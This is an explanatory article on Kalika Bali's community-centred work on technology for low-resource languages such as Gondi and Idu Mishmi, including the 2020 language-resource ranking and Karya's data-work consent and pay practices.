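# Kalika Bali on building language technology with the communities that speak the language

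## Who Kalika Bali is and what she argues

Kalika Bali is a linguist at Microsoft Research India in Bangalore. She works on language technology, software that processes speech or text, such as translation, speech recognition, digital dictionaries and chatbots. Most of this software works well in a few languages and badly, or not at all, in the rest. Bali argues that people who speak the neglected languages should help decide what developers build for them, and that a system succeeds only if it benefits those speakers. Her staff profile, Microsoft Research's *Kalika Bali*, lists her as a Senior Principal Researcher and mentions her place on TIME magazine's first list of influential people in AI, in 2023.

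### From phonetics to Microsoft

Bali's first degree was in chemistry. She discovered linguistics by accident, when she went to collect a university application form for her sister and read the prospectus. She trained as a phonetician, a specialist in speech sounds, went to York for doctoral studies and then taught at the University of the South Pacific in Fiji, as she recounted in a 2022 Stanford podcast episode. A Belgian speech company that wanted to start working on Indian languages contacted her there. Engineers still built speech systems largely from handwritten rules, so companies needed people who knew phonetics. By 2024, when she appeared on Microsoft Research's podcast *Ideas*, she had worked at Microsoft Research for almost 18 years.

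Bali's motive came from her years in Belgium and London, when speakers of English, French and German were getting speech technology as a convenience. She thought that in India it could give access to people who had none, because they could use it by talking even if they could not read.

When Bali told colleagues that she wanted to work on the world's most marginalized languages, they warned her that she would only marginalize herself. Even for Hindi, the biggest language in India, they suggested she work on German instead. The career risk was real, since researchers need to publish and, as she remembers it, nobody would publish a paper only on Indian languages. The resistance has eased, though she still meets some of it when the work involves the languages with the least data.

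### What "low-resource" means

These languages are usually called "low-resource", which Bali uses to mean that they lack the digital and linguistic material developers need to build technology. She says the term does not imply that the languages or their cultures are poor. In most cases, she attributes the missing material to society also marginalizing the speakers socially and economically. The communities are not necessarily small. Gondi, one of the languages she has worked on, has around three million speakers, more than Welsh.

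Other researchers use the term more loosely. For *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, Nigatu, Tonja and colleagues (2024) read 150 papers on such languages and found no agreed definition. Some papers based the term on politics and money, some on a shortage of speakers, experts or devices, and some on missing datasets and tools. A few included the community's say in what gets built. This matters because two languages with equally little data can need different things. Warlpiri in Australia and Numma-guhooni in Kenya are both in the lowest class for data, but Warlpiri has four times as many speakers, is stable and has a dictionary tool, while Numma-guhooni is endangered.

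### The 2020 ranking

That class comes from a paper Bali co-wrote, *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), which begins by comparing Dutch and Somali. Dutch has about 29 million native speakers and Somali about 18 million, but Dutch had 2 million Wikipedia articles and Somali 5,500. Two large catalogues of language datasets listed 69 items for Dutch and 2 for Somali.

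The team then placed languages on two scales. For labelled data, material that people have annotated for some task, they counted entries in those two catalogues. For unlabelled text they counted Wikipedia pages. Six classes came out of it, and Joshi, Santy and colleagues gave them names and sizes:

| Class | Name | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | Warlpiri, Wallisian, Bora | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
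| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | Cherokee, Bhojpuri, Navajo | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | Zulu, Konkani, Irish | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | Indonesian, Ukrainian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | The Underdogs | Russian, Vietnamese, Dutch | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | The Winners | English, Spanish, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

Class 0 makes up 88% of the 2,485 languages in the table, but the world has more than 7,000. The languages outside the table probably have no more resources than those in class 0, so the true share may well be above 88%. A Microsoft feature article describes the 88% as a share of the world's languages and puts eight languages at the top instead of seven. Bali, apparently speaking from memory, told the podcast there were five categories, with five languages in the highest.

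The counting is crude, since a catalogue entry scores one whether it holds an hour of speech or a thousand. Developers had begun to train models on large amounts of raw text in many languages at once, hoping that a skill learned from labelled English examples might carry over to languages without labelled examples. The counts were good enough to test that hope. Joshi, Santy and colleagues thought the method would help class 3 languages, which have plenty of text, but would only widen the gap for class 0 languages, which have almost none.

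Grammar is a further obstacle. The team took a standard database of the structural features of languages and found that 549 of its 1,139 categories occurred in classes 0 to 2 but not in classes 3 to 5, so a model trained on the well-supplied languages in the higher classes has no examples of them. Amharic has nine such features, while the related language Arabic has none. One multilingual system that matched English sentences to their translations had an error rate of about 61% for Amharic and 8% for Arabic. The comparison is suggestive at best, because Arabic also has far more data.

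The team wanted conferences to ask every author whether their method extends to other languages. They feared that special tracks for work on low-resource languages would marginalize those languages further, but Bali now counts such tracks as a sign of progress.

The gap has grown since 2020. In *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026) counted the models and datasets on Hugging Face, the main site where developers share them, using archived copies from each December between 2020 and 2025. English gained up to 50,000 models in a year, while languages at the bottom, such as Kuanyama and Wolaytta, gained about four. Of the 6,003 languages in the study, 2,171 had no model.

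That leaves some 3,800 with at least one, but this count may overstate progress since 2020. A single multilingual model can list hundreds of languages, and Occhini and colleagues caution that a listing shows that someone has made an effort, not that the system works. The two studies also counted different things, so the evidence for a widening gap comes from the Hugging Face series, not from a comparison with the 2020 table. The number of models per language starts to fall much more steeply at about rank 116, and nearly all the languages above that point are official languages of states or international bodies, which supports Bali's account of the cause.

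### Benefit to users before benchmark scores

Bali also disagrees with her field about what counts as progress, so more data alone would not satisfy her. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with language, usually measure progress on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, scored so that systems can be compared. Joshi, Barnes and colleagues (2019), with Bali as last author, complain in *Unsung Challenges of Building and Deploying Language Technologies* that researchers get caught up in small gains on these tests and forget that the purpose is to be useful to somebody. Their examples of use include reading news written in another language and asking a health question where there is no doctor. In the Stanford interview, Bali said more bluntly that a gain of a point or two irritates her when nobody can say what effect it has in the real world.

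In the 2019 paper, the team looked at systems already deployed in poor rural areas and found that the successful ones started small inside the target community, worked closely with its members and gave people a strong reason to take part.

Learn2Earn, a Microsoft Research quiz service that people reached by ordinary phone call, taught farmers in central India about their rights under the Forest Rights Act. One advertisement reached 150 people and 17 of them called. The service paid users to take part and to bring in friends, and within seven weeks it had more than 17,000 users. In Bangladesh, an advice service texted farmers weather and crop information. Many villagers had no phone, so the developers made sure the leader of each village self-help group received the messages and passed them on, and put up posters for people the texts could not reach.

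Mobile Vaani, a voice platform run by the Indian organisation Gram Vaani, is the most instructive case because it launched twice. In 2011 staff of partner charities promoted it and told people what it was for. Users formed expectations the platform could not meet, and growth stalled. Some months later Gram Vaani relaunched it with trained, paid volunteers from the communities and let people find their own uses. Use grew quickly during a teachers' strike in the state of Jharkhand, when callers used it to air grievances, and by 2019 it had over 100,000 users a month.

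This evidence is fairly thin. The team picked systems that had succeeded and looked for what they shared, without checking whether failed projects had done the same things. They acknowledge that some of the systems did not use low-resource languages at all. Learn2Earn's growth shows that people will make calls and recruit friends for money, which does not establish that they wanted the service. Mobile Vaani comes closest to a test, because the same organisation tried two approaches with the same product, and the one that began with community members did better.

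### The 4D process

Bali turned this outlook into a working method with Monojit Choudhury, a former Microsoft colleague who also co-wrote the 2020 ranking. They adapted the method from design thinking and named it the 4D process, after its steps: discover, design, develop and deploy.

Discovering means finding out what people need before proposing anything. Bali told the podcast that technologists arrive thinking about machine translation and speech recognition. Her team described such possibilities to speakers of Idu Mishmi, a very small community in north-east India, who said they wanted a dictionary on their phones. Before building Shiksha, an AI assistant for schoolteachers, her group also interviewed more than a hundred teachers around India and learned that lesson plans were a great burden. Shiksha therefore drafts a full plan in under seven minutes, and the teacher can then ask for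 changes, such as an easier activity.

The design step also happens with the community, and it covers the architecture of a system as well as its screens. Bali's example is the many apps that verify users by telephone number. Many women in India have no mobile number of their own, and others have one but would be unsafe giving it out. These apps shut out both groups at the first step, even when translated perfectly into their language. Designers have to learn about the problem early enough to find another way to verify users.

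Bali took part in an earlier project, VideoKheti, which offered farming videos to people with little schooling. According to Joshi, Barnes and colleagues, the farmers were comfortable with a mixture of large buttons, pictures and some voice input. They found that speech alone, which might seem the obvious interface for these users, was enough only for long lists or keyword searches.

Development and deployment go together, so the team builds something quickly, gives it to people to try, allows it to fail and revises it. This is common practice in software, but Mobile Vaani's first launch gives some reason for caution, because an early version disappointed people and held the platform back. When a trial fails, part of the loss is the time the community gave. Bali's preference for starting with low-tech tools reduces that loss. She tells younger researchers that a simple tool often has the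 larger effect and can lead to more ambitious work later.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made the third step easier but given communities less control over it. Developers who once spent years collecting and labelling data can now adapt an existing model with a fairly small dataset, which Bali finds exciting. In 2022 she also pointed out that a small community in Finland or the Russian Arctic could once take a free toolkit, gather its own sentences and train its own translation system with a little help, but it cannot train a large model. It has to wait for a university or a big company to take an interest, or keep using older tools that their makers may stop maintaining.

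### Fairness and economic viability

Bali gives two reasons for doing this work, the first of which is fairness. In the Microsoft article, she defines her job as making sure that nobody is shut out of a technology because of the language they speak, and she holds that AI should do for everyone else whatever it does for English speakers. For her this is about access to ordinary things. If the state publishes its forest laws and welfare schemes in Hindi, people who don't read Hindi cannot know what they are entitled to. She has made this case to general audiences in *The giant leaps in language technology -- and who's left behind*, a talk that TED released as a podcast in 2021, and under the title *Can language technology help language communities?* at a TEDx event.

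Bali does not think fairness obliges anyone to stay within a small language. English brings jobs, and she objects to people who enjoy a prestigious language themselves but leave others the burden of preserving a dialect. She also sees ways besides language that a system can fail people. According to Outlook Business, she argued at the India AI Summit in 2026 that Western AI models largely overlook caste because their data come from societies with other divisions.

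Her second argument is that the work is economically viable and necessary, though she says some people regard it as a "feel-good" exercise. She points out that some of these languages have millions of speakers, and that fifteen years earlier nobody thought even Hindi was viable.

The Hindi precedent is a fair reply to people who dismissed Hindi, but it is harder to apply to languages with fewer resources. Bali offers no figures for costs or revenue, and by her own account the speakers of low-resource languages are usually poor, which makes them less attractive customers than their numbers suggest. So far, large numbers of speakers have not strongly attracted developers. Occhini and colleagues found that, among languages with at least one model, the number of speakers accounts for only about 30% of the variation in how many models a language has. Igbo, with some 31 million speakers, has as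 many models as Breton, with about 200,000. This gap could mean that companies are overlooking a market, as Bali believes, or that public money and official status matter more than customers do. For Idu Mishmi, with fewer than 15,000 speakers, a commercial case is hard to imagine, so the argument has to rest entirely on fairness.

Bali's employer also stands to gain if she is right about the market. She told Stanford that her laboratory judges its projects by their benefit to Microsoft as well as by their scientific and social impact. It builds no products itself, but Microsoft's product groups can take up its research. The laboratory also releases some work openly and has spun off other projects, including Karya, a platform that pays people to produce language data. After her TED talk, Bali received hate mail asking why a Microsoft researcher was talking about low-resource languages at all.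 She has herself raised the problem that researchers publish from language data and technology companies make money from it, while the people who supplied it remain invisible.

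## Gondi and Idu Mishmi: what two communities asked for and received

Bali's group has done much of its work on neglected languages under Project ELLORA (Enabling Low Resource Languages), which Microsoft says began in 2015. Gondi and Idu Mishmi are two of the project's languages. The researchers started the Gondi work because they wanted enough data to build machine translation, and they looked for ways to make collecting it worthwhile for speakers. The Idu Mishmi approached the researchers and asked for a dictionary.

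### The Gondi speakers

Gondi is a Dravidian language of central and southern India. *Learnings from Technological Interventions in a Low Resource Language* (Mehta, Santy and colleagues, 2020), with Bali as last author, gives the number of speakers as 2.3 million in one passage and 3 million in another. It also gives the 2011 census count of 2.7 million, about a quarter of the 11.3 million people in the Gond tribe.

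Despite these numbers, Gondi has little official support. It is not on the constitution's list of recognised languages, which according to the team rules it out for schooling and government job exams. The state of Chhattisgarh, however, began allowing primary teaching in Gondi in 2020. All India Radio, the only radio station permitted to broadcast news, has no regular Gondi bulletin.

Gondi also has no single variety to build for. Its speakers are spread over six states, and each state's main language has influenced the local variety. A 1994 survey found seven dialects whose speakers could not understand one another. Joshi, Barnes and colleagues noted in 2019 that Gondi has no official script either. The project chose Devanagari, the script of Hindi, but many contributors typed in Latin letters when unsupervised.

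The main partner was CGNet Swara, a telephone news service used by people in the forests of Chhattisgarh. Callers record local news in Gondi, and trained journalists check it before publication. The service receives about 500 calls a day, according to *Found in Translation* (Shiyas, 2022), an article produced in partnership with Microsoft India.

### Collecting data that people could also use

Translation systems learn from sentences paired with their translations. The team cites an estimate that a usable system needs at least 100,000 pairs, so it tried to design every activity to produce training data and also give Gonds something they could use at once. The team thought people would keep contributing if they could point to a result.

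In 2020 they reported on a dictionary, a set of children's books, an app called Adivasi Radio and a phone quiz. In a longer paper under the same title, Mehta, Diddee and colleagues (2022) added a WhatsApp service and the translation system. Three Gondi speakers judged samples from each source, and the quality scores below are their average ratings out of 100.

| Activity | Participants | Output | Pay | Quality |
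|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary workshops, 2014–2018 | 80–100 | 3,500 words | Not reported | Not scored |
| Book workshop, 2018 | About 20 | 230 books, about 8,000 sentences | Food, travel and lodging only | 65.4 |
| Adivasi Radio, March–June 2020 | 164 | 17,756 sentences, 10,105 usable | None, though some were partner staff | 58.6 |
| WhatsApp, May–September 2021 | 55 | 37,173 sentences, just under 12,000 usable | None after a paid trial | 36.5 |
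| Phone quiz | 557 | Speakers' phone numbers | Mobile credit | Not scored |

CGNet Swara had started on the dictionary before the researchers joined. At seven workshops, speakers from the six states compiled a thesaurus of the words used in each area, including eight for water. Participants at an eighth workshop then chose among these words. The resulting dictionary became an Android app in which users enter a Hindi or Gondi word and read or hear its equivalent in the other language. CGNet Swara hoped it would let teachers who didn't know Gondi talk to pupils who spoke only Gondi.

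In 2020 the team described the chosen words as ones that all the groups could understand, but by 2022 they no longer thought so. Mehta and colleagues concluded that the thesaurus would have served the classroom better, because a child who knows only the local word for water gets no help from a dictionary that lists a different one. They also reconsidered who had wanted a common standard. CGNet Swara had reported overwhelming agreement, but the people at the workshops were mostly educated and bilingual, and people who spoke only Gondi had played little part.

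The book workshop went best. For ten days, volunteers from three states worked in teams of four or five to translate Hindi stories into Gondi. Bilingual members explained the Hindi, people who spoke only Gondi helped find the right words, and the more educated members wrote down the translation. The teams argued a good deal over vocabulary, which probably improved the quality. The stories went online with the non-profit publisher Pratham Books, and printed copies went to primary schools in Chhattisgarh. Bali told Microsoft Research's podcast in 2024 that there was no book available for Gondi, though she presumably meant schoolbooks.

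Many of the volunteers wanted to keep translating at home, so the team built Adivasi Radio for them. The app shows a Hindi word or sentence, and the user types the Gondi translation. In its first month, seven people translated 601 items, and one of them did 493. Use rose during the first Covid lockdown, but six people, mostly CGNet Swara staff, still supplied the majority of the sentences. The team added offline translation after users complained of weak connections. It also added a button for skipping doubtful sentences, which people then used to avoid long ones.

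Adivasi Radio also collected Gondi stories and news and read them aloud in a synthetic voice, so that people who could not read could listen. Speakers were supposed to be able to use this part at once, but hardly anyone did. Most users were bilingual and accustomed to much more material in Hindi.

Some people had no room on their phones for another app, so the team moved to WhatsApp, using a service that cost about $350 a month plus a charge per message. In February 2021 it tried paying contributors for each sentence they translated. Careful contributors sometimes spent over ten minutes on one sentence and asked their neighbours for the right word. They stopped when they saw others earning more with bad translations. The team threw out nearly 12,000 sentences, ended the payments and recommended a fixed salary for translators instead.

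Mehta and colleagues take this as evidence for relying on volunteers, which goes too far. The WhatsApp samples given to the judges came from the training data, apparently after the researchers had removed the paid sentences, and they still scored worst. The book translators worked together in a room with supervision, while the WhatsApp contributors worked alone. That difference, rather than payment, could explain the scores.

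The phone quiz ran in Dantewada, a rural district of Chhattisgarh, before a by-election. It reused Learn2Earn with a message in Gondi about voting. Callers earned mobile credit for answering every question correctly and for referring others. Of the 557 callers, 313 got everything right, 104 of them on their first call. Only about 8% were women. The earlier campaign on forest rights had spread by referral, but this one depended on promotion, averaging 48 callers a day while the team advertised it and four a day afterwards.

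The quiz also fits the team's principle poorly, because it produced no translations or recordings for training. Its "dataset" was a list of phone numbers of Gondi speakers the researchers could invite to later workshops. Mehta and colleagues do not mention asking the callers for their consent to this.

### How well the translation system worked

According to Microsoft's feature article, the project collected more than 60,000 translations. After cleaning, 26,240 remained, about a quarter of the team's original target. The team used these to adapt mT5, a multilingual model that had been trained on Hindi but not on Gondi.

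The system translated much better from Gondi into Hindi than from Hindi into Gondi. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100, was 30.9 into Hindi and between 12.6 and 15.6 into Gondi, depending on the version. Unfortunately, Hindi websites would need to be translated into Gondi to be readable for Gonds. The team had found the dictionary more useful for training this system than in schools, but it still helped very little. Extra training on text generated from the dictionary raised the small model's score from 14.3 to 14.9.

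The three judges' assessment of the Gondi output was more favourable than its BLEU scores. They gave it 63.2 out of 100 on average and found that it mostly kept the meaning but had spelling mistakes, poor punctuation and stray Hindi words. It scored higher than the human translations from Adivasi Radio and WhatsApp, on which the model had been trained. With three judges and 40 sentences each, this ranking is not very reliable. A more serious problem was that the training data mixed at least three dialects, so the output did not fully suit speakers of any of them.

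The team also tested whether a weak system could help people translate. They compressed the model from 2.28 gigabytes to 400 megabytes so that it could run offline on a phone. Translators then worked through 150 Hindi sentences with a panel of suggested Gondi words. On average they used 3.66 of the 5.56 words suggested, or about two thirds, but told the researchers that only about half of the suggestions were accurate and useful. The team does not explain the gap. They wanted to learn whether suggestions made translation faster or better, but they do not report the comparison with unaided translation that would be needed to show this.

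By their own account, none of these efforts reached large-scale or lasting use among Gonds.

### Idu Mishmi: a dictionary first

The Idu Mishmi live in Arunachal Pradesh, in India's far north-east. Bali estimated in 2022 that their language had fewer than 15,000 speakers, and more recent estimates are nearer 11,000. Most also speak Hindi or English well and own smartphones, so they did not need translation to use the internet. Bali told Stanford that the community wanted to be present in the digital world so that other people would know they and their language existed, and did not want technology that would change their lives.

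The Idu Mishmi also needed written material for teachers, because the state government had agreed to let primary schools teach the language. Bali thought speech recognition would not help, since the Idu Mishmi could read well but had little to read in their own language. They also disagreed about how to write it, with some people accepting a script that scholars had devised from phonetic symbols and others opposing it.

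Bali calls a dictionary app "zero research" from her field's point of view. Engineers have known for years how to make one, so building one yields no new method and probably no paper. She thought it was worth doing because teachers needed it immediately and later tools would depend on it.

It is unclear whether schools ever received the digital dictionary. Microsoft's undated article describes work on a "framework" for it and shows a research intern with community members in the village of Hunli, but reports no release. The Arunachal Times reported that the Idu Mishmi Cultural and Literary Society launched its own app, apparently in December 2020, with slightly under a thousand words and a promise to add more. If that date is right, the community already had a small app when Bali described the request in 2022. It is also unclear whether the two efforts were connected.

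*Keyboards for the Endangered Idu Mishmi Language*, by Kakolu Ramarao (2026), reports that a community committee had adopted an official Latin-based script in 2018 and that linguists completed a first dictionary the same year. The community also had a school textbook, and the language became an optional school subject in 2021. This is more written material than Bali's account suggests, but people had no keyboard for typing the official script and improvised with ordinary letters. Kakolu Ramarao has since published an Android keyboard, which is in use in teacher training. This supports Bali's case for simple tools, and suggests that the community lacked one even simpler than the dictionary.

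Work on Mundari, a language spoken by about a million people in eastern India, began with a study of the community's needs, which Microsoft sponsored in 2018 with the university IIT Kharagpur. The first product was a word game for schoolchildren. The partners then worked on translation and speech systems. Speakers translated Hindi sentences using software that suggested the next Mundari word, and a woman and a man recorded the translations on Karya's app to provide a synthetic voice.

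### Steven Bird's criticism

The best-known critic of this kind of work is Steven Bird of Charles Darwin University in Australia, who has worked for years in an Aboriginal community in Arnhem Land. In *Local Languages, Third Spaces, and other High-Resource Scenarios* (Bird, 2022), he objects that technologists describe small languages by what they lack. He argues that when the problem is defined as missing data, the solution is always more data and the standard set of tools, and technologists become the rescuers. He cites as an example the 2019 paper by Joshi, Barnes and colleagues, which describes empowering people through "disruptive" technology.

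Joshi, Barnes and colleagues wrote that their focus on Gondi would "empower the Gondi community" and would guide ventures that plan to bring "disruptive language technologies" to under-served communities. Both phrases present the community as a recipient of outsiders' work. Judging the whole paper by these phrases is a little unfair, since its main advice is to start small inside a community and work closely with its members.

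In *Designing Language Technologies for Social Good*, Mukhija, Choudhury and Bali (2021) group the 2019 paper with an earlier one by Bird as strong critiques of technology built without its users. They wrote this the year before Bird singled out the 2019 paper, so they were not replying to him. They are right to group the two, because both papers judge technology by what it does for people's lives. But they object that neither paper offers a systematic way of finding out what users want.

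Mehta and colleagues disagree with Bird about what small languages need. They consider it fairly uncontroversial that everyone should be able to use the internet in a language they are comfortable in, and see the ethical difficulties as lying in the methods. They add that doing nothing is also questionable, because minority speakers then have to learn a dominant language to get by. Bird questions the goal itself, arguing that many people already use a larger language with the outside world and keep the local one for family, place and knowledge. He quotes Roland Kuhn, who reports that of the Indigenous communities his team had spoken with, only the Inuit showed much interest in machine translation. The others preferred tools for learning and using their language.

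The Idu Mishmi request fits Bird's account very well, as does bilingual Gonds' indifference to the Gondi material on Adivasi Radio. His argument is weaker for people who speak only Gondi, because they have no larger language to use instead. How much this matters depends on how many of them there are, and the sources disagree. According to Microsoft's article, very few Gondi speakers understand any other language, while Mehta and colleagues describe a younger generation that is bilingual.

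In the earlier paper, *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology* (2020), Bird argues that outside experts should support a plan the community has already settled on. He lists Aikuma, an app he helped to build and which inspired Adivasi Radio, among projects in which he put capturing data ahead of self-determination.

The Idu Mishmi project again does well on this point. The speakers made the first approach and said what product they wanted, and Bird himself observes that a dictionary app can matter as a mark of digital recognition as well as a reference tool. Riba reported that in December 2025 the community's cultural society also released the second edition of a code of research ethics, which it expects every researcher to follow.

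The Gondi record is mixed. CGNet Swara's workshops had been running for years and the children's books came out of enthusiasm, but the idea for the translation aid came from partner organisations, not Gonds. The dictionary also illustrates Bird's warning that no community speaks with a single voice. Mehta and colleagues quote that warning as a criticism of their own work and wonder whether outsiders should arbitrate between groups. Researchers who need a standard language for their own system seem poorly suited to that role.

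Bird also asks which products reach people, how much of the money goes to Indigenous participants and whether the work can continue after the project ends. Mehta and colleagues concede that they fall short on lasting use. They argue that they were not exploitative, because each activity advanced one of five conditions for keeping a language in use, such as having uses for it or a motive to speak it. Bird relies on the same five conditions, but he warns that technology must do something the dominant language does not already do, or people will go back to that language. Adivasi Radio failed in this way. Their defence also rests largely on what the books and software could do in future.

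### Claims of social benefit

*Beyond Good Intentions* (Ousidhoum, Zambare and Abdalla, August 2026) is a more recent criticism of what researchers promise. It examines 100 papers on multilingual and low-resource language technology. Of these, 55% gave serving communities as a goal and 48% gave reducing inequality. The team found weak support for such claims in 42% of the papers, for instance anecdotes, warnings of a threat or citations of the researchers' own work. They also compared ten of the papers with ten on similar tasks in high-resource languages, mainly English and Chinese. The low-resource papers more often promised broad benefits, such as disaster relief or calmer ethnic relations, even when the product was a benchmark.

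The percentages are rough because the team chose the papers partly by searching for words such as "decolonization" and read mainly abstracts and introductions, so they may have missed qualifications later in the papers. But their proposed test is easy to apply. They ask whether a paper shows how its technical product would lead to the claimed benefit, and whether anyone would make the same claim about a high-resource language.

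Both Gondi papers conclude that reviving Gondi may help bring peace, but this claim is poorly supported. Insurgents in the region recruit in Gondi, and children who cannot study in their mother tongue drop out of school more often, which the team argues makes them likelier to join the insurgency. There is evidence for the link between language and dropping out, but the project measured neither school attendance nor recruitment, and its 3,500-word dictionary is only remotely connected to either. The papers' narrower claims are better supported because the team counted what it collected, had speakers judge it and published the failures.

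For Idu Mishmi, the promised benefit was modest and took few steps to reach. A teacher would look up a word and use it in class. It would be easy to check whether teachers do this, but Microsoft's account describes use in schools only as a future possibility.

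## Karya: consent, pay and ownership for people who supply language data

The Gondi team stopped paying for translations in 2021 because people earned more by working carelessly than by working carefully. Karya, an organisation that also began at Microsoft Research India, pays people by the task. It offers low-income people small language jobs on a phone, such as reading sentences aloud, and sells the resulting data to organisations that develop AI. Bali calls Karya her favourite project. According to TIME, she is an unpaid member of its oversight board.

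### From research project to data supplier

Karya began because Bali's colleague Vivek Seshadri wanted to bring digital work to villages. Bali told Microsoft Research's podcast that she got involved when she mentioned how much data the languages she worked on needed. Manu Chopra, who developed the idea with Seshadri, had visited a data company in Mumbai where men labelled images in a hot, dirty room for 30 rupees an hour. He told TIME that the data sold for at least ten times as much.

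In 2021 Chopra, Seshadri and Safiya Husain set Karya up as an independent non-profit with a grant from Microsoft Research. Microsoft owns no share of it but buys its data. Karya trades through an Indian company that must give any profit to a sister non-profit. Chopra says this removes the temptation to cut wages to win contracts. When TIME's reporter visited in 2023, Karya relied on grants to pay the salaries of all 24 full-time staff.

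The reporter was sceptical at first because of Sama, another data company that began as a non-profit fighting poverty. Sama later became a for-profit business, and some of its Kenyan workers earned under $2 an hour working on material for ChatGPT that they said traumatised them. Karya told him it had refused four offers of content moderation work that would have exposed its workers to such material.

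Karya had paid about 30,000 people by then. Karya's *End of The Year 2025* (2025) lists 134,565 registered workers and includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among the organisation's partners. By July 2026, Karya had registered more than 200,000 workers.

### The 2020 speech study

Bali and nine colleagues tested whether people who had never used a smartphone could supply good speech data. Their paper, *Crowdsourcing Speech Data for Low-Resource Languages from Low-Income Workers* (Abraham, Goel and colleagues, 2020), explains that researchers in India usually record university students, who are easy to reach but often speak differently from people in villages. The team chose Marathi, which has over 83 million speakers but little recorded speech for developers to use.

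The researchers recruited three groups of twelve people. One group lived in Amale, a tribal village with no mobile signal, and another in a slum in Kolhapur, where most families had a member affected by leprosy. The third was made up of engineering students in Mumbai. Everyone had two weeks to read 3,000 sentences from children's stories into an app that worked offline and had hand-drawn buttons. They lent phones to the two poorer groups.

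To check quality, the team ran the Marathi recordings through a speech recogniser trained on Hindi, a related language, and counted how many matched the sentence on the screen. They then trained the recogniser on part of the recordings and tested it again on the rest.

| Group | Recordings | Hours | Matched before training | Matched after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 29,561 | 30.6 | 67.6% | 71.2% |
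| Village | 26,593 | 34.8 | 63.9% | 81.7% |
| Slum | 36,317 | 43.9 | 65.1% | 76.9% |

The village recordings improved most, probably because the recogniser had been trained on little speech like them. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the poorer groups' data was as good as the students'. The first test supports this, since the three groups scored within four points of each other. The second is harder to interpret because all the participants read the same sentences and the team does not mention keeping any speakers back for the test, so the recogniser may only have adapted to their voices. Reading from a textbook also captures a villager's accent but not the words she would choose herself.

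The groups differed more in how they felt about the work. Only one of the students mentioned pride in Marathi. Many students called the task boring, but nobody in the other two groups did. One woman in Amale had so little to read that she picked up the newspaper traders wrapped their samosas in, and she welcomed the stories. Neighbours sat together, took turns at the same sentence and helped older people with the phone, although the researchers had expected people to record alone because the app needed quiet.

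### What the women in Odisha thought they were making

Before the Marathi study, the researchers asked participants for consent and told them that the recordings would go online. Bali's experience with Oriya, also called Odia, shows that participants can misunderstand even a simple explanation. She told Stanford in 2022 that the women recording Oriya had been told that phones already had voice assistants and that their speech would help make one for Oriya. Bali considers this explanation fairly accurate, but most of the women thought that the assistant would speak in their own voices and that they would be telling callers about their language, state and culture.

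The mistake was reasonable, since an outsider has no reason to know that developers use recordings differently for synthetic voices and for speech recognition. They make synthetic voices from particular speakers, as the Mundari project did with one woman and one man. To train a system that recognises speech, they combine recordings from many people, and users never hear any of them.

"Explainable AI" usually refers to methods for showing why a system produced a particular answer. Bali argues that it should also include explaining the technology to the people who supply its data. This demands more than a signature, because informed consent requires people to understand what their data will be used for. Most of these women did not, even though nobody had lied to them. A form would not have revealed this, so somebody had to ask the women what they thought they were making.

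Karya's workers in Karnataka also knew little about AI when TIME visited. Chopra said it worked best to tell them they were "teaching the computer to speak Kannada", the state's main language. That explanation is clear and true, but it leaves out who will use the data. The workers were reading sentences about tuberculosis for a health charity that wanted to answer people's questions about the disease. Karya also planned to sell the recordings to AI companies that had no particular interest in tuberculosis. TIME does not report whether the workers knew this. Someone could gladly help a health charity and still object to a later buyer, so for consent, knowing about the resale matters at least as much as knowing how a speech model works.

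In 2025 Karya and the Aapti Institute wrote a code of conduct that covers informed consent, fair pay and complaints. Karya describes these as principles it aspires to and uses the code to review its own work. It has not published an outside audit of whether it follows the code.

### A little over the minimum wage, or twenty times it

In 2022 Bali said that Karya used a formula to price every task, and that even the simplest paid at least the minimum wage set by each Indian state. In 2024 she told Microsoft Research's podcast that workers got "a little over the minimal wage". But a Microsoft video listed under her name, *Karya is creating ethical AI datasets and lifting rural Indians from poverty*, gives a much higher figure of 20 times the minimum.

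TIME's reporting supports the higher figure, at least for one project. Chandrika, a teacher in Karnataka, received 2,570 rupees for about six hours of reading aloud, or 428 rupees an hour. She was also due a 50% bonus once Karya had checked her recordings, which would raise the rate to about 640 rupees an hour. TIME calls the basic rate nearly 20 times the Indian minimum, which implies a minimum of about 21 rupees an hour. That minimum is a low benchmark, since work in the nearby fields paid 350 rupees a day, or about 44 an hour over an eight-hour day. Karya's basic rate was still roughly ten times what this casual labour paid.

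The lower figure may come from counting time differently. In the Marathi study, each participant earned 3,000 rupees, at one rupee per sentence. Abraham and colleagues compared this with 2,814 rupees, Maharashtra's minimum wage for two weeks of eight-hour days. On that basis, the pay was 7% above the minimum. But participants fitted the work around their lives, and the team does not report their hours. Chandrika's group completed 1,287 tasks in about six hours, or one every 17 seconds. At that speed, 3,000 sentences would take 14 hours, and the pay would be about 214 rupees an hour, more than eight times the minimum.

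Bali did not explain her 2024 phrase, so this is only a guess. Karya's rates had also risen. A trial listed in the AEA RCT Registry (2022), a public register of economics experiments, still offered about one rupee per task, while Chandrika's payment works out at two rupees. By February 2026, according to NDTV, Karya was paying $5 an hour for reading aloud, $10 for subtitling and up to $25 for the most technical tasks. In its MIT Solve competition entry, *Karya*, the organisation claims to pay an average of 20 times the local minimum wage, but gives no calculation.

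Bali also thinks high pay improves the data. She told TIME that the data she gets from Karya typically has an error rate below 1%, which is rare. The Gondi team had the opposite experience when it paid per sentence. Karya's bonus may explain the difference, because workers earn a third of their money only after someone has checked their work. A recording of a sentence read aloud is also much easier to check than a translation into a language with seven dialects.

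### Too few hours of work

For most workers, the bigger limitation is how little work there is. Chandrika's group finished every available task in about six hours. Karya told its workers that the work was a supplement to their income and capped lifetime earnings at $1,500, after which someone else would take their place. Chopra admitted in 2023 that none of the 30,000 workers had reached the cap. He said Karya could easily find workers but struggled to find customers.

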